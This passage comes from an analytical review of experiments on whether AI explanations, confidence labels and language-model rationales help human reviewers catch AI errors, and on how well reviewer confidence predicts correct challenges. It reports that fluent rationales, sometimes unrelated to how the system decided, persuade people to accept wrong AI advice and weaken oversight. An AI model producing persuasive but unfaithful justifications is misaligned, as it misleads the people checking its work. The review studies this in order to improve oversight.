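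Confidence labels didn't improve students' overall accuracy in the 2024 vehicle experiment either. The adviser labelled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Students rejected more wrong advice when it was labelled "somewhat" confident, but they also rejected more correct advice.

### Checking work that is already finished

Details about a system may be more useful for checking an answer than for producing one. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people looked more closely at additional information when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when they also received a recommendation.

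In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested the timing of AI help with eight sleep specialists, who marked brief disturbances in overnight recordings of patients. The specialists worked alone, with help from the start, or with help only after they had finished, as a check on their own marks. The help was either a black-box version that gave only the system's detections or a transparent version that also explained them, for instance by highlighting the parts of the signals that had most influenced each one.

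Transparent help worked best when the specialists used it as a final check. Their accuracy on individual disturbances was then about 30% better, at the median, than with black-box help. Checking afterwards also made their count of disturbances more accurate, which matters most for diagnosis.

Specialists who have already marked a recording can see where the system's marks differ from their own and recheck the signal there. Their earlier marks also record a judgement that the system could not have influenced. This fits the apartment-price experiments, in which clear models no longer made it harder for people to correct errors once they had priced the apartments themselves. Kraft and colleagues had also set the system to favour false alarms over missed disturbances, because a specialist can check and dismiss a false alarm.

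With only eight specialists, the 30% figure is uncertain. The advantage over unaided specialists appeared when the researchers scored everyone against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who moves towards the AI's answers. Transparent help and final checks both took more time, and most specialists preferred to have help from the start. The roles also differ from those in an appeal, because the system checked a person's work and the person decided whether to accept its corrections.

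### How much information is enough?

The best-known experiment on the amount of information measured trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec tested three levels of explanation with online students whose classmates had graded their work. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless they were told how its algorithm worked. Too much detail eroded that trust. The level of explanation made no difference among students who received the grade they expected.

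These disappointed students were in much the same position as a refused loan applicant. But the experiment didn't score challenges, so it can't show whether a moderate explanation reassured only the students whose grades were right or also those with good reason to complain. Research on forecasting often has a similar limitation. *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings*, for example, reports experiments on sales predictions designed to find ways to make people rely more on algorithms, but greater reliance is an improvement only when the algorithm's advice is good.

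Experiments that score people's answers don't show that one amount of information is best. A list of inputs was enough to improve demand forecasts, while the vehicle operators benefited from a detailed explanation of the adviser's calculations. In the apartment-price experiments, showing people even two weights hurt their performance.

### What reviewers need in order to use the information

The successful experiments suggest that information helps when reviewers have relevant knowledge, can see where it applies, and have something to check the result against. No experiment varied all three conditions, and the successful ones did not all meet them in the same way.

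Private knowledge matters most clearly in demand forecasting, where people could tell from the list of inputs when to use what they knew. The vehicle operators had no private knowledge, since the map and mission data were on the screen. They could still check the adviser's calculations against the map, which mainly helped them accept correct advice. Perhaps people can confirm correct advice using information they share with the system, but need private knowledge to catch errors. That would explain why partial information reduced false challenges in so many of these experiments without increasing the number of errors found.

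Reviewers need more than the ability to check the result. Zhang and colleagues told participants after every case whether they and the AI had been right, and participants knew which attribute the model lacked. The participants still gained nothing, because that attribute added so little.

Revealing an important omission is also not enough. The weights in the apartment-price experiments revealed one, but they hampered people unless a message pointed out the odd layout or people had already priced the apartments themselves.

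A refused loan applicant usually knows things that aren't in the model's inputs. If the list of inputs leaves out a recent promotion at work, the applicant can see that the model didn't use it. But the list doesn't show whether the promotion would have changed the decision. Unlike the students steering ships, the applicant also doesn't get a score after each attempt.

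## Do written rationales from language models help reviewers catch errors?

A language model can write a paragraph that appears to tell a refused applicant whether a recent promotion would have changed the decision. For example, it might write that the promotion doesn't make up for a short credit history. Such paragraphs are easy to read, and a model can write them for wrong refusals as readily as for right ones. Charts and statistics can also make a model look competent, but somebody has to choose them, whereas a language model can write new reasons for every answer.

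The reasons may also be unrelated to how the system reached its answer. In one experiment described below, an image classifier diagnosed skin conditions, and a separate language model then wrote reasons for each diagnosis. The reasons could sound medically sensible, but they didn't describe what the classifier had done.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that, for a given recommendation, an AI will write the same kind of explanation whether or not the recommendation is correct. Formally, Pr(e | x, θ) = Pr(e | x), where e is the explanation, x is the AI's recommendation and θ is the correct answer. If this assumption holds, a reader can't learn anything from the explanation about whether to believe the recommendation.

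A rationale for a wrong answer usually has to misstate a fact, leave one out or give one the wrong weight, and a reviewer who knows the subject may notice. Rationales can therefore help reviewers catch errors, but only if reviewers notice such flaws more often than the fluent text persuades them to accept a wrong answer.

### Better with right advice, worse with wrong advice

Khanna and colleagues tested this with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs suited a patient, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each question, students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024), and then divided the points again. About half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasoning. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time,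 while students had averaged 62% on similar questions without help.

"Accuracy" here means the average probability that students finally gave to the correct drug:

| | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Students mostly went along with wrong advice even without an explanation. The explanations removed about a third of the resistance that was left.

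Students who first chose the correct drug were in the situation closest to a reviewer's. When the AI wrongly contradicted them, they ended up giving the correct drug 35.7% of the time without an explanation and 21.3% of the time with one. When students first chose the wrong drug and the AI was right, explanations raised their accuracy by almost the same amount, from 74.6% to 88.4%. So explanations were about as effective at making students abandon a correct objection as a mistaken one.

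Khanna and colleagues also estimated how much students overrated the AI. For each decision, the researchers calculated how accurate the student would have to think the AI was for the change in probabilities to be rational. For example, a student who raises the probability they assign to the recommended drug from 30% to 85% is treating the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85% for this example, but its formula yields 77%.) Students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, compared with its true accuracy of 73%.

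Students overrated the AI even without explanations. Those who saw only the recommendation treated it as 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations therefore accounted for less than a third of the overestimate when the AI was right, but slightly more than half when it was wrong. A good explanation may remind a student of something true about the drug, so a high figure is not necessarily a mistake when the AI is right, but the increase when the AI was wrong is harder to justify. Explanations also led students to concentrate their probabilities on fewer drugs, slightly more so when the AI was wrong.

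Some students saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues had expected these numbers to make students more cautious about the explanations, but when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. Among students who received explanations, those who saw probabilities still gave the correct drug 11.6% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation. They may have done better partly because the AI's second choice was sometimes the correct drug.

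### How the gains and losses add up

Whether explanations improve decisions on average depends on how often the AI is right:

Net effect = (share right × gain when right) − (share wrong × loss when wrong)

The figures from Khanna and colleagues give a gain of 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points. If the gain and loss per case stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time.

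The positive total came entirely from cases where the AI was right. Students did worse when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer is needed, so the total doesn't show that they caught more errors. It also gives every point of accuracy equal weight. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than three and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good.

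The calculation should use the share of right decisions among the cases a reviewer sees. Suppose a bank's model is right in 90% of its refusals, but in only 40% of the refusals that applicants appeal. For an officer who reads only the appeals, the calculation becomes 0.40 × 6.3 − 0.60 × 4.9, a loss of 0.4 points. Rationales could therefore help staff who check every decision but hinder staff who handle complaints about the same model. This assumes that loan officers would respond as the medical students did, which nobody has tested.

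### Laypeople and skin photographs

People without medical training showed a similar pattern in a study by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

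The researchers asked 623 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier labelled ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Some people saw only the classifier's answer and its confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures.

| Change in accuracy with AI help | Answer and confidence only | With written reasons |
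|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| All photographs | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

Compared with the bare answer, the written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The harm per case was larger than the benefit, but the overall effect was positive because the AI was right in ten of twelve cases. The extra harm was statistically significant (p = .035), but the differences in overall accuracy between the kinds of explanation were not.

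A plausible rationale can mislead reviewers. In one case, the classifier mislabelled an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's rationale was that the two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's rationales rarely included signs that were absent. More often, the rationales cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see in the photograph. A layperson who looked back at the mole would find some asymmetry and might take that as confirmation of the label.

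The quality of the written reasons didn't help people catch errors either. Dermatologists rated the explanations for quality. When the AI was right about a photograph, people did better with poor written reasons than with poor heatmaps or poorly matched images, which suggests that they weren't judging the reasons by their quality. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

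### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong AI answers barely reduced the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Written reasons raised overall accuracy the least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the answer alone, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that doctors check an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople use it to form a view.

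The doctors may have resisted bad advice, but the task makes it hard to tell. Without AI, they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. They therefore had few correct answers to lose when the AI was wrong, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that they resisted it. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task has a related weakness. The researchers called people "deferential" if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and found more such people among the students. But someone who ignored the AI and didn't know the disease would also fit that description.

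The doctors were also less resistant when the AI answered before they did. Among those who saw written reasons, the share who met the definition of deferential was 19 percentage points higher with this order. However, written reasons made doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely, while for laypeople they weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues divided their medical students by the accuracy and confidence of their first answers. Explanations helped most among students with below-average accuracy and above-average confidence, whom the researchers call overconfident novices. This group gained 14.9 points when the AI was right and lost 3.7 when it was wrong, for a net gain of 9.9 points. Students who were more accurate but less confident gained 3.6 points and lost 12.4, for a net loss of 0.7. (The researchers split the groups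 at the median, so "novice" and "expert" are relative terms among students.)

Explanations reduced accuracy more among the more competent students, partly because their accuracy was higher to begin with. Without explanations, students who were competent but unsure gave the correct drug 22.4% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 8.6% for overconfident students. This analysis was exploratory, and the tests of whether competence increased the harm were not significant. Still, the pattern is worrying for institutions that rely on careful reviewers, because the people most able to spot an error may also defer to a persuasive explanation.

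Khanna and colleagues therefore propose selective transparency, giving explanations only where they are likely to help. They estimate that explaining every recommendation would be worth $1.82 billion a year across 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses, and that explaining only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. Nobody tested either policy, and the higher estimate is seriously flawed because it applies a gain of 4.7 points to all diagnoses, when only the less competent half of the students gained that much. The other half would receive no explanations and gain nothing, so the average gain would be about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining to everyone.

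The same problem affects the paper's estimate for explaining only the AI's more confident recommendations. A gain of 4.4 points on 52% of cases averages about 2.3 points overall. The dollar amounts also appear to be a hundred times too small. An improvement of 3.3 points across 500 million diagnoses, at the paper's $11,000 per error, would be worth about $182 billion. Withholding explanations only from competent but unsure students would avoid a small loss in this experiment, but the system would have to identify those students beforehand.

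*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that rationales can help experts. In this experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a brief answer (p = .040), and 12.2 points more often than those with no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

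However, GPT-4 also got slightly more cases right when asked to reason step by step (16 of 20, compared with 15 when it answered briefly). That extra case could account for up to five points of the 7.2-point advantage over the brief answer, if every radiologist followed the AI on it and would otherwise have got it wrong. The advantage also became less certain after the researchers allowed for differences between the radiologists (p = .081). The reasoning may well have helped, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of better advice.

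A third format listed five possible diagnoses with reasons for each, and radiologists who saw it did no better than those working alone. This seems to conflict with Cohen and colleagues' finding that explaining every option helped with law-school questions. But GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in only 65% of cases, so the radiologists had worse advice as well as a different explanation.

### More agreement without better decisions

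Rationales have also changed decisions outside medicine. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions about 48 innovations. These were real submissions to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve, according to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation without reasons, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

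Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendation and those who also saw its reasons both made better decisions than people working alone. Those who saw reasons followed the recommendation more often, but their decisions were no better than those of the other AI group. Evaluators agreed with the AI more often when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. The study also found some evidence that rationales led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas.

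Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* explains that the researchers use the term "productive override" for a case in which a person detects and corrects an AI error, which this report calls a correct challenge. Rationales made evaluators less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. That would explain why agreeing more often with a useful AI didn't improve their decisions, since the benefit of following more good advice could be lost by following more bad advice.

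Versions of the paper differ on how well evaluators given rationales performed. The 2025 conference abstract reports that both AI groups outperformed people working alone. A later version, which iStart quotes, concludes that recommendations without reasons improved decisions and that narrative explanations did not. Neither version reports that adding reasons to the recommendations improved decisions. Whether an early-stage idea deserves to go forward is also a matter of judgement, so an "error" is less clear-cut than on a prescribing question.

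*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same combination in a preregistered experiment with known answers. In each of 20 cases, 320 participants judged either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a rationale that GPT-4o had been told to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right.

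The researchers expected more persuasive rationales to make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The rationales did affect how often people followed the AI, with the clearest increase for neutral rationales. Extremely persuasive rationales had less effect, perhaps because participants noticed the exaggerated language. Reviewers may therefore be more easily swayed by a measured explanation than by an exaggerated one.

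Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to recognise errors. People who also saw a rationale relied on the predictions more, but much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral rationale were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive rationale. These analyses were exploratory, and the difference between 30% and 23% could be due to chance.

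### Missing the flaw in a welcome verdict

A reviewer could also challenge a decision by finding a fault in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's reasoning to test how well people find them. They showed each of 800 participants one picture and a short description of a moral situation, with the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added a detail that wasn't in the picture or description.

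The last column gives d′, calculated here by treating reports of errors in sound reasoning as false alarms:

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | n/a |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

People were worst at noticing missing steps. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may fill in a missing step because it seems too obvious to mention. This matters because missing steps were also the most common fault in the reasoning the researchers examined from six AI models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the examples.

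People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29). Among participants shown flawed reasoning, agreement averaged 4.08 out of 7 for those who missed the flaw and 3.30 for those who found it. Readers may check less carefully when they like the conclusion, but finding a flaw could also make them agree less, and participants answered the question about errors before rating their agreement. Park and colleagues state that their results don't show that agreement causes inattention.

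This could help applicants who appeal. Someone refused a loan dislikes the verdict and may read the reasons more critically than the officer who already thinks the refusal was right. However, the study didn't test people with a stake in the outcome. Finding a flaw in the reasoning also doesn't prove that the verdict is wrong, and the researchers planted errors in the reasoning for both correct and incorrect verdicts.

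Readers reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning sounded tentative, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it sounded confident, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these averages seem to include sound reasoning as well as flawed reasoning, because they are too low to come from flawed reasoning alone. Part of the drop could therefore be due to fewer false alarms.

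Using another model to check the reasoning has similar limits. When the researchers asked AI models specifically about missing premises, the models found 90% of the omissions but also objected to half of the sound reasoning. With a broader prompt that described several kinds of error, they found 79% of the omissions and objected to 20% of the sound reasoning. The targeted question caught more omissions mainly because it made the models more likely to object in general.

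### Why rare errors become harder to catch

Most of these experiments used OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 that were wrong in a fifth to a third of cases. With a more accurate model, the net-effect formula gives more weight to the gain and less to the loss. If the gains and losses that Khanna and colleagues measured stayed the same, explanations from a model that was right 99% of the time would improve accuracy by 6.2 points. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because people who already follow a very accurate model have less to learn from its reasons.

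Even a perfectly rational reviewer would find the few remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a student must choose among five drugs and knows how often the AI is right. Khanna and colleagues assume that the AI's mistakes are spread evenly across the four wrong drugs. An AI with accuracy μ therefore recommends the correct drug with probability μ and each wrong drug with probability (1 − μ)/4. If the AI disagrees with the student, the student would still prefer their own answer only if, before seeing the AI's recommendation, they thought it more than 4μ/(1 − μ) times as likely as the AI's choice.

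Their model also treats a persuasive explanation as multiplying the weight that a reader gives to the recommendation. The last column supposes, purely for illustration, that it doubles that weight:

| AI accuracy | How many times likelier the student's answer must seem | With a persuasive rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 11 | 22 |
| 90% | 36 | 72 |
| 99% | 396 | 792 |

Few reviewers can be nearly 400 times as sure of their own answer as of the AI's. Deferring to a model that is 99% accurate is usually sensible, and it leaves far fewer errors than relying on a weaker model. But a reviewer who would have caught some of the weaker model's mistakes will let most of the stronger model's mistakes stand. A rationale adds to the pressure to agree unless it contains a flaw the reviewer can recognise.

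Reviewers also have less reason to look for flaws when they seldom find any. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee more reliable AI, which fails rarely but unpredictably. An early sign of this came from the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, where people with a detailed display rejected fewer wrong recommendations when the system was more reliable. A reviewer who checks every rationale closely has to read about four to find each error when one decision in four is wrong, and about a hundred when one in a hundred is wrong.

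## How well does a reviewer's confidence predict that a challenge is right?

Reviewers' stated confidence is too weak a predictor of whether their challenges are right for an institution to consider only the confident ones. Many challenges to an accurate model are mistaken, so a good predictor would be useful. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their diagnoses. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and accepted its recommendation in 395 of those. In the 104 cases where they still disagreed, their final diagnosis was correct only 33 times. (The AI may have been wrong in a few more, since a clinician can reject a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one.) Professors were right in 11 of 26 such cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior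 residents in 8 of 48.

An office with 104 challenges like these would want to find the 33 correct ones quickly. Ranking them by confidence works only if reviewers are more confident when they are right, and metacognitive sensitivity measures how far this is true.

### A small difference in confidence

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (*Won't you see my neighbor?*, 2022) asked 149 online workers to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 60 photographs as baseball. The photographs came in three blocks of 20, and most of those without baseball showed other sports. The classifier was right on 14 images in each block, and participants learned its answer after every prediction. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four images most similar to the photograph according to the classifier's internal features.

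In the last block, the similar images helped people predict more labels correctly, with an average of 14.3 out of 20 compared with 12.8 for those who didn't see them. A score of 14.3 is still modest, because anyone who assumed that the classifier never erred would have got 14.

People with the extra information were slightly less confident, averaging 4.75 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.89. The statistical test treats all 5,960 ratings as independent, although they came from 149 people, so the difference is less certain than its p-value (below .001) suggests.

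Glasgow and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a correct prediction changed with confidence. Each extra point of confidence multiplied those odds by about 1.13 (a coefficient of 0.12). Someone who was right 65% of the time at one level of confidence would be right about 68% of the time at the next. Combined with the groups' average scores, this implies that people without the similar images were right roughly 54% of the time when they reported no confidence and 71% when they reported extremely high confidence. With the similar images, the figures would be about 60% and 76%.

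The information made people about five percentage points more accurate at any given level of confidence. It did not measurably strengthen the link between confidence and accuracy, which was about equally weak in both groups.

If the ratings followed a normal curve with the spread implied by the published test, a randomly chosen correct prediction would have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one roughly 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. Suppose an appeals office receives 100 challenges, 32 of them correct, and its reviewers' confidence is equally informative. If the office read only the more confident half, it would find about 17 or 18 of the correct challenges, compared with about 16 if it chose half at random.

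The similar images also made participants worse at judging for themselves whether a photograph was about baseball, which is usually obvious. Those who saw only the photograph were right 98% of the time. Those who also saw the similar images were right 99% of the time before the images appeared and about 93% afterwards. For one photograph, only 56% of them gave the right answer, compared with 99% of the other group. Seeing what the classifier considered similar apparently changed how they saw the photograph, which weakened the independent view a reviewer needs to notice a wrong decision.

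### Explanations that reduced overconfidence

*Knowing (Not) to Know*, published in *Information Systems Research*, reports a larger fall in confidence and better evidence that the fall was useful. In the first of its two experiments, 149 German estate agents had to price four apartments to within 10% of the listing price, and the best performers earned bonuses. For each apartment, they could predict the price themselves or leave it to an AI without seeing the AI's price first. Beforehand, some agents saw charts of how each of the eight inputs generally affected the AI's prices, along with three worked examples.

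Agents without the charts expected to get 54.2% of their prices right but got 10.8% right. Those with the charts expected 43.7% and got 14.4%. Overconfidence therefore fell from 43.3 percentage points to 29.3, almost entirely because the agents rated their own ability lower. Neither their accuracy nor their opinion of the AI's accuracy improved significantly.

The agents also handed more apartments to the AI, 54% instead of 41%, and made better choices about which ones to keep. The average error across the apartments fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. Leaving every apartment to the AI would have cut it to about €114,000, so the agents were still keeping too many.

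Since the agents began with far too much confidence, anything that lowered it would have improved their calibration. The second experiment tested whether the explanation also helped people tell their good judgements from their bad ones. Finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans, and could again hand each one to an AI. The researchers recruited 200 professionals and analysed 152 after excluding inattentive participants. They knew which loans people tended to get right because a separate group had already attempted them.

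| | Accuracy of the earlier group | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans people tended to get right | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Other loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Confidence fell for both kinds of loan, but nearly twice as much for the ones people tended to get wrong. The explanation therefore made confidence a slightly better guide to accuracy. The difference in confidence between the two kinds grew from 2.3 points to 5.2, still far below the 34-point difference in accuracy. Overall overconfidence fell from 11.8 points to 4.2.

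People were already too cautious on the loans they were good at judging, and the explanation made them more cautious. The paper warns that experts may come to undervalue their own judgement and hand over work they would have done well. Similarly, a loan officer reviewing a refusal might correctly think it is wrong but no longer feel sure enough to object.

These results are the opposite of the usual finding that people grow more confident as they learn more. Confidence fell mainly among professionals who said the AI's approach differed from their own. It barely changed among those who saw a close match, apart from a small and uncertain rise on the loans people tended to get right. The paper's explanation is that a surprise prompts people to question their own reasoning. For example, an estate agent who had never thought much about the year of construction might see that the AI gives it a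 lot of weight and wonder what else they have been missing.

The timing probably mattered too. Participants saw the AI's general logic before they saw any case and never saw its answer while deciding. Oskamp's judges, by contrast, could fit each new page about the man to a view they had already formed. Readers can do the same with an explanation that arrives with a decision, because they can ask whether it sounds right for this case without asking how good their own method is.

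However, the experiment didn't randomise whether people agreed with the AI's logic. After seeing the explanation, participants rated how similar its logic was to their own, and the researchers compared high raters and low raters separately with the whole control group. People who thought the AI worked differently may have been less confident to begin with.

### When the person who objects is right

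A reviewer who challenges a decision has to disagree with an actual answer, which can also lower their confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, each of 440 participants decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much that player had given them. They rated their confidence, saw an estimate supposedly from an AI, then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

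The researchers made up the estimate, setting it above or below whatever the participant had predicted, and no AI had analysed the conversation. Participants were less confident after the advice, and confidence fell most among those who rejected it. These participants became less sure of a judgement they had kept, although they had little reason to follow a number made up to contradict them.

Every participant received conflicting advice, so some of the fall might have come from rating the same judgement twice. But other studies also suggest that contradiction matters. In an earlier experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, dermatologists' average confidence hardly changed when they saw a classifier's answers (65.0% before, 66.8% after), but the answers had opposite effects on confidence depending on whether the classifier agreed with them.

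Advice can have a different effect when it doesn't contradict a decision someone has already made. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In their second study, they randomly assigned some of the 300 participants to receive a language model's suggestions, which raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI. Participants hadn't committed to a plan beforehand, so the suggestions gave them ideas to use without challenging a choice they had made. In the first study, participants could choose whether to see the advice, and those who declined became more confident in themselves. Someone who rejects advice after reading it may therefore feel quite different from someone who never read it.

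The 440-person experiment suggests that being contradicted may normally make people doubt themselves, even when they are right to object. A refused applicant who writes "I may be wrong, but I think this debt isn't mine" could have as good a case as one who is certain. If contradiction lowers everyone's confidence by the same amount, ranking challenges by confidence gives the same order, but fewer people reach a fixed threshold such as "at least 80% sure". Salvador's account doesn't show whether people with correct predictions lost more or less confidence than the rest.

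Doubt can be a sign that the AI is wrong. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites two studies in which incorrect AI advice lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and one in which it did not. An office that screened out hesitant reviewers would lose that signal.

Confidence also affects which reviewers submit a challenge. Among the participants in Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. If reviewers behave similarly, many of the least confident give up before submitting a challenge. Those who remain will tend to report similar levels of confidence, so their ratings are less useful for choosing between their challenges.

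### Whose confidence deserves trust?

An institution might do better by learning which reviewers are reliable and giving their challenges more weight. *Knowing What You Know*, a November 2026 paper by authors at the accounting software company Docyt, argues that this is possible because calibration is a stable trait. Its data cover 541,621 checks over six months by 483 bookkeepers, who confirmed or corrected an AI's categories for financial transactions. The paper counts a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it.

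The bookkeepers never stated their confidence, so the researchers inferred it from a behavioural score. The score is higher for people who work at a steady pace, act consistently and rarely revise their own decisions. Among those who seldom revised, the researchers distinguished "experts", whose corrections survived 99.2% of the time, from an "overconfident" group, whose corrections survived 5.2% of the time. The overconfident group had the higher behavioural score, 76.2 compared with 70.1, so judging reviewers by how decisive they seemed would have favoured the group whose corrections rarely survived.

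That warning is useful, but the contrast between 99.2% and 5.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers split the two groups by survival rate, with a cut-off at 85%, which guaranteed a large difference. The overconfident group must also have made very few corrections. Bookkeepers corrected 29% of the transactions, or about 157,000, and around 98.4% of those corrections survived, according to the paper, which leaves about 2,500 that were overturned. Even if all of them belonged to the 577 cases in the overconfident group (each case is one bookkeeper working for one client), that would be only four or five per case. Some of these bookkeepers may have approved nearly everything and made an occasional mistake.

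The evidence that calibration is a trait is also weak. Corrections survived about 99% of the time whether a bookkeeper had worked on a client's accounts for one week or more than sixteen, and the paper concludes that people don't acquire calibration on the job. But a 99% survival rate leaves almost no room for improvement, and an experienced bookkeeper with a new client counts as a beginner. A correction also survives if nobody looks at it again. The paper acknowledges that survival depends on the other reviewers' judgement and that its results come from a single company.

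Stated confidence is also hard to turn into a personal score. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures of how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. All 17 gave consistent results across two halves of the same person's data, but most gave inconsistent results when people repeated the test. Scores based on 50 judgements were also about three times as noisy as scores based on 400. A bank could perhaps collect 400 judgements from a loan officer, but most applicants will file only one appeal.

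People's average confidence was a weak guide to their accuracy in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 270 people predicted strangers' incomes alone, then with an AI that reported its confidence, then alone again. In the first stage, more confident people were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation was 0.06 while they worked with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, neither distinguishable from zero. Their confidence had moved towards the AI's average of 80%, although they were right only 64% of the time alone. This shift was smaller when participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Showing reviewers the model's confidence could therefore make their own confidence ratings less informative.

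Seniority can also mislead. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, expert doctors examining patients' gullets were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was accurate, but they were more likely to change a correct decision to an incorrect one. A filter based on confidence would have favoured the experts in both situations.

### Could confidence still help to sort challenges?

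Even a weak signal can be useful when combined with others. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) combined people's answers with those of AI models and gave more weight to confident answers. Using confidence made the combined answers more accurate when neuroscientists and language models tried to tell real research abstracts from altered ones, but made no difference when people and image classifiers identified objects in noisy pictures. In both tasks, the comparison without confidence left out the machines' confidence as well as the people's, so part of the benefit in the first task may have come from the machines' confidence.

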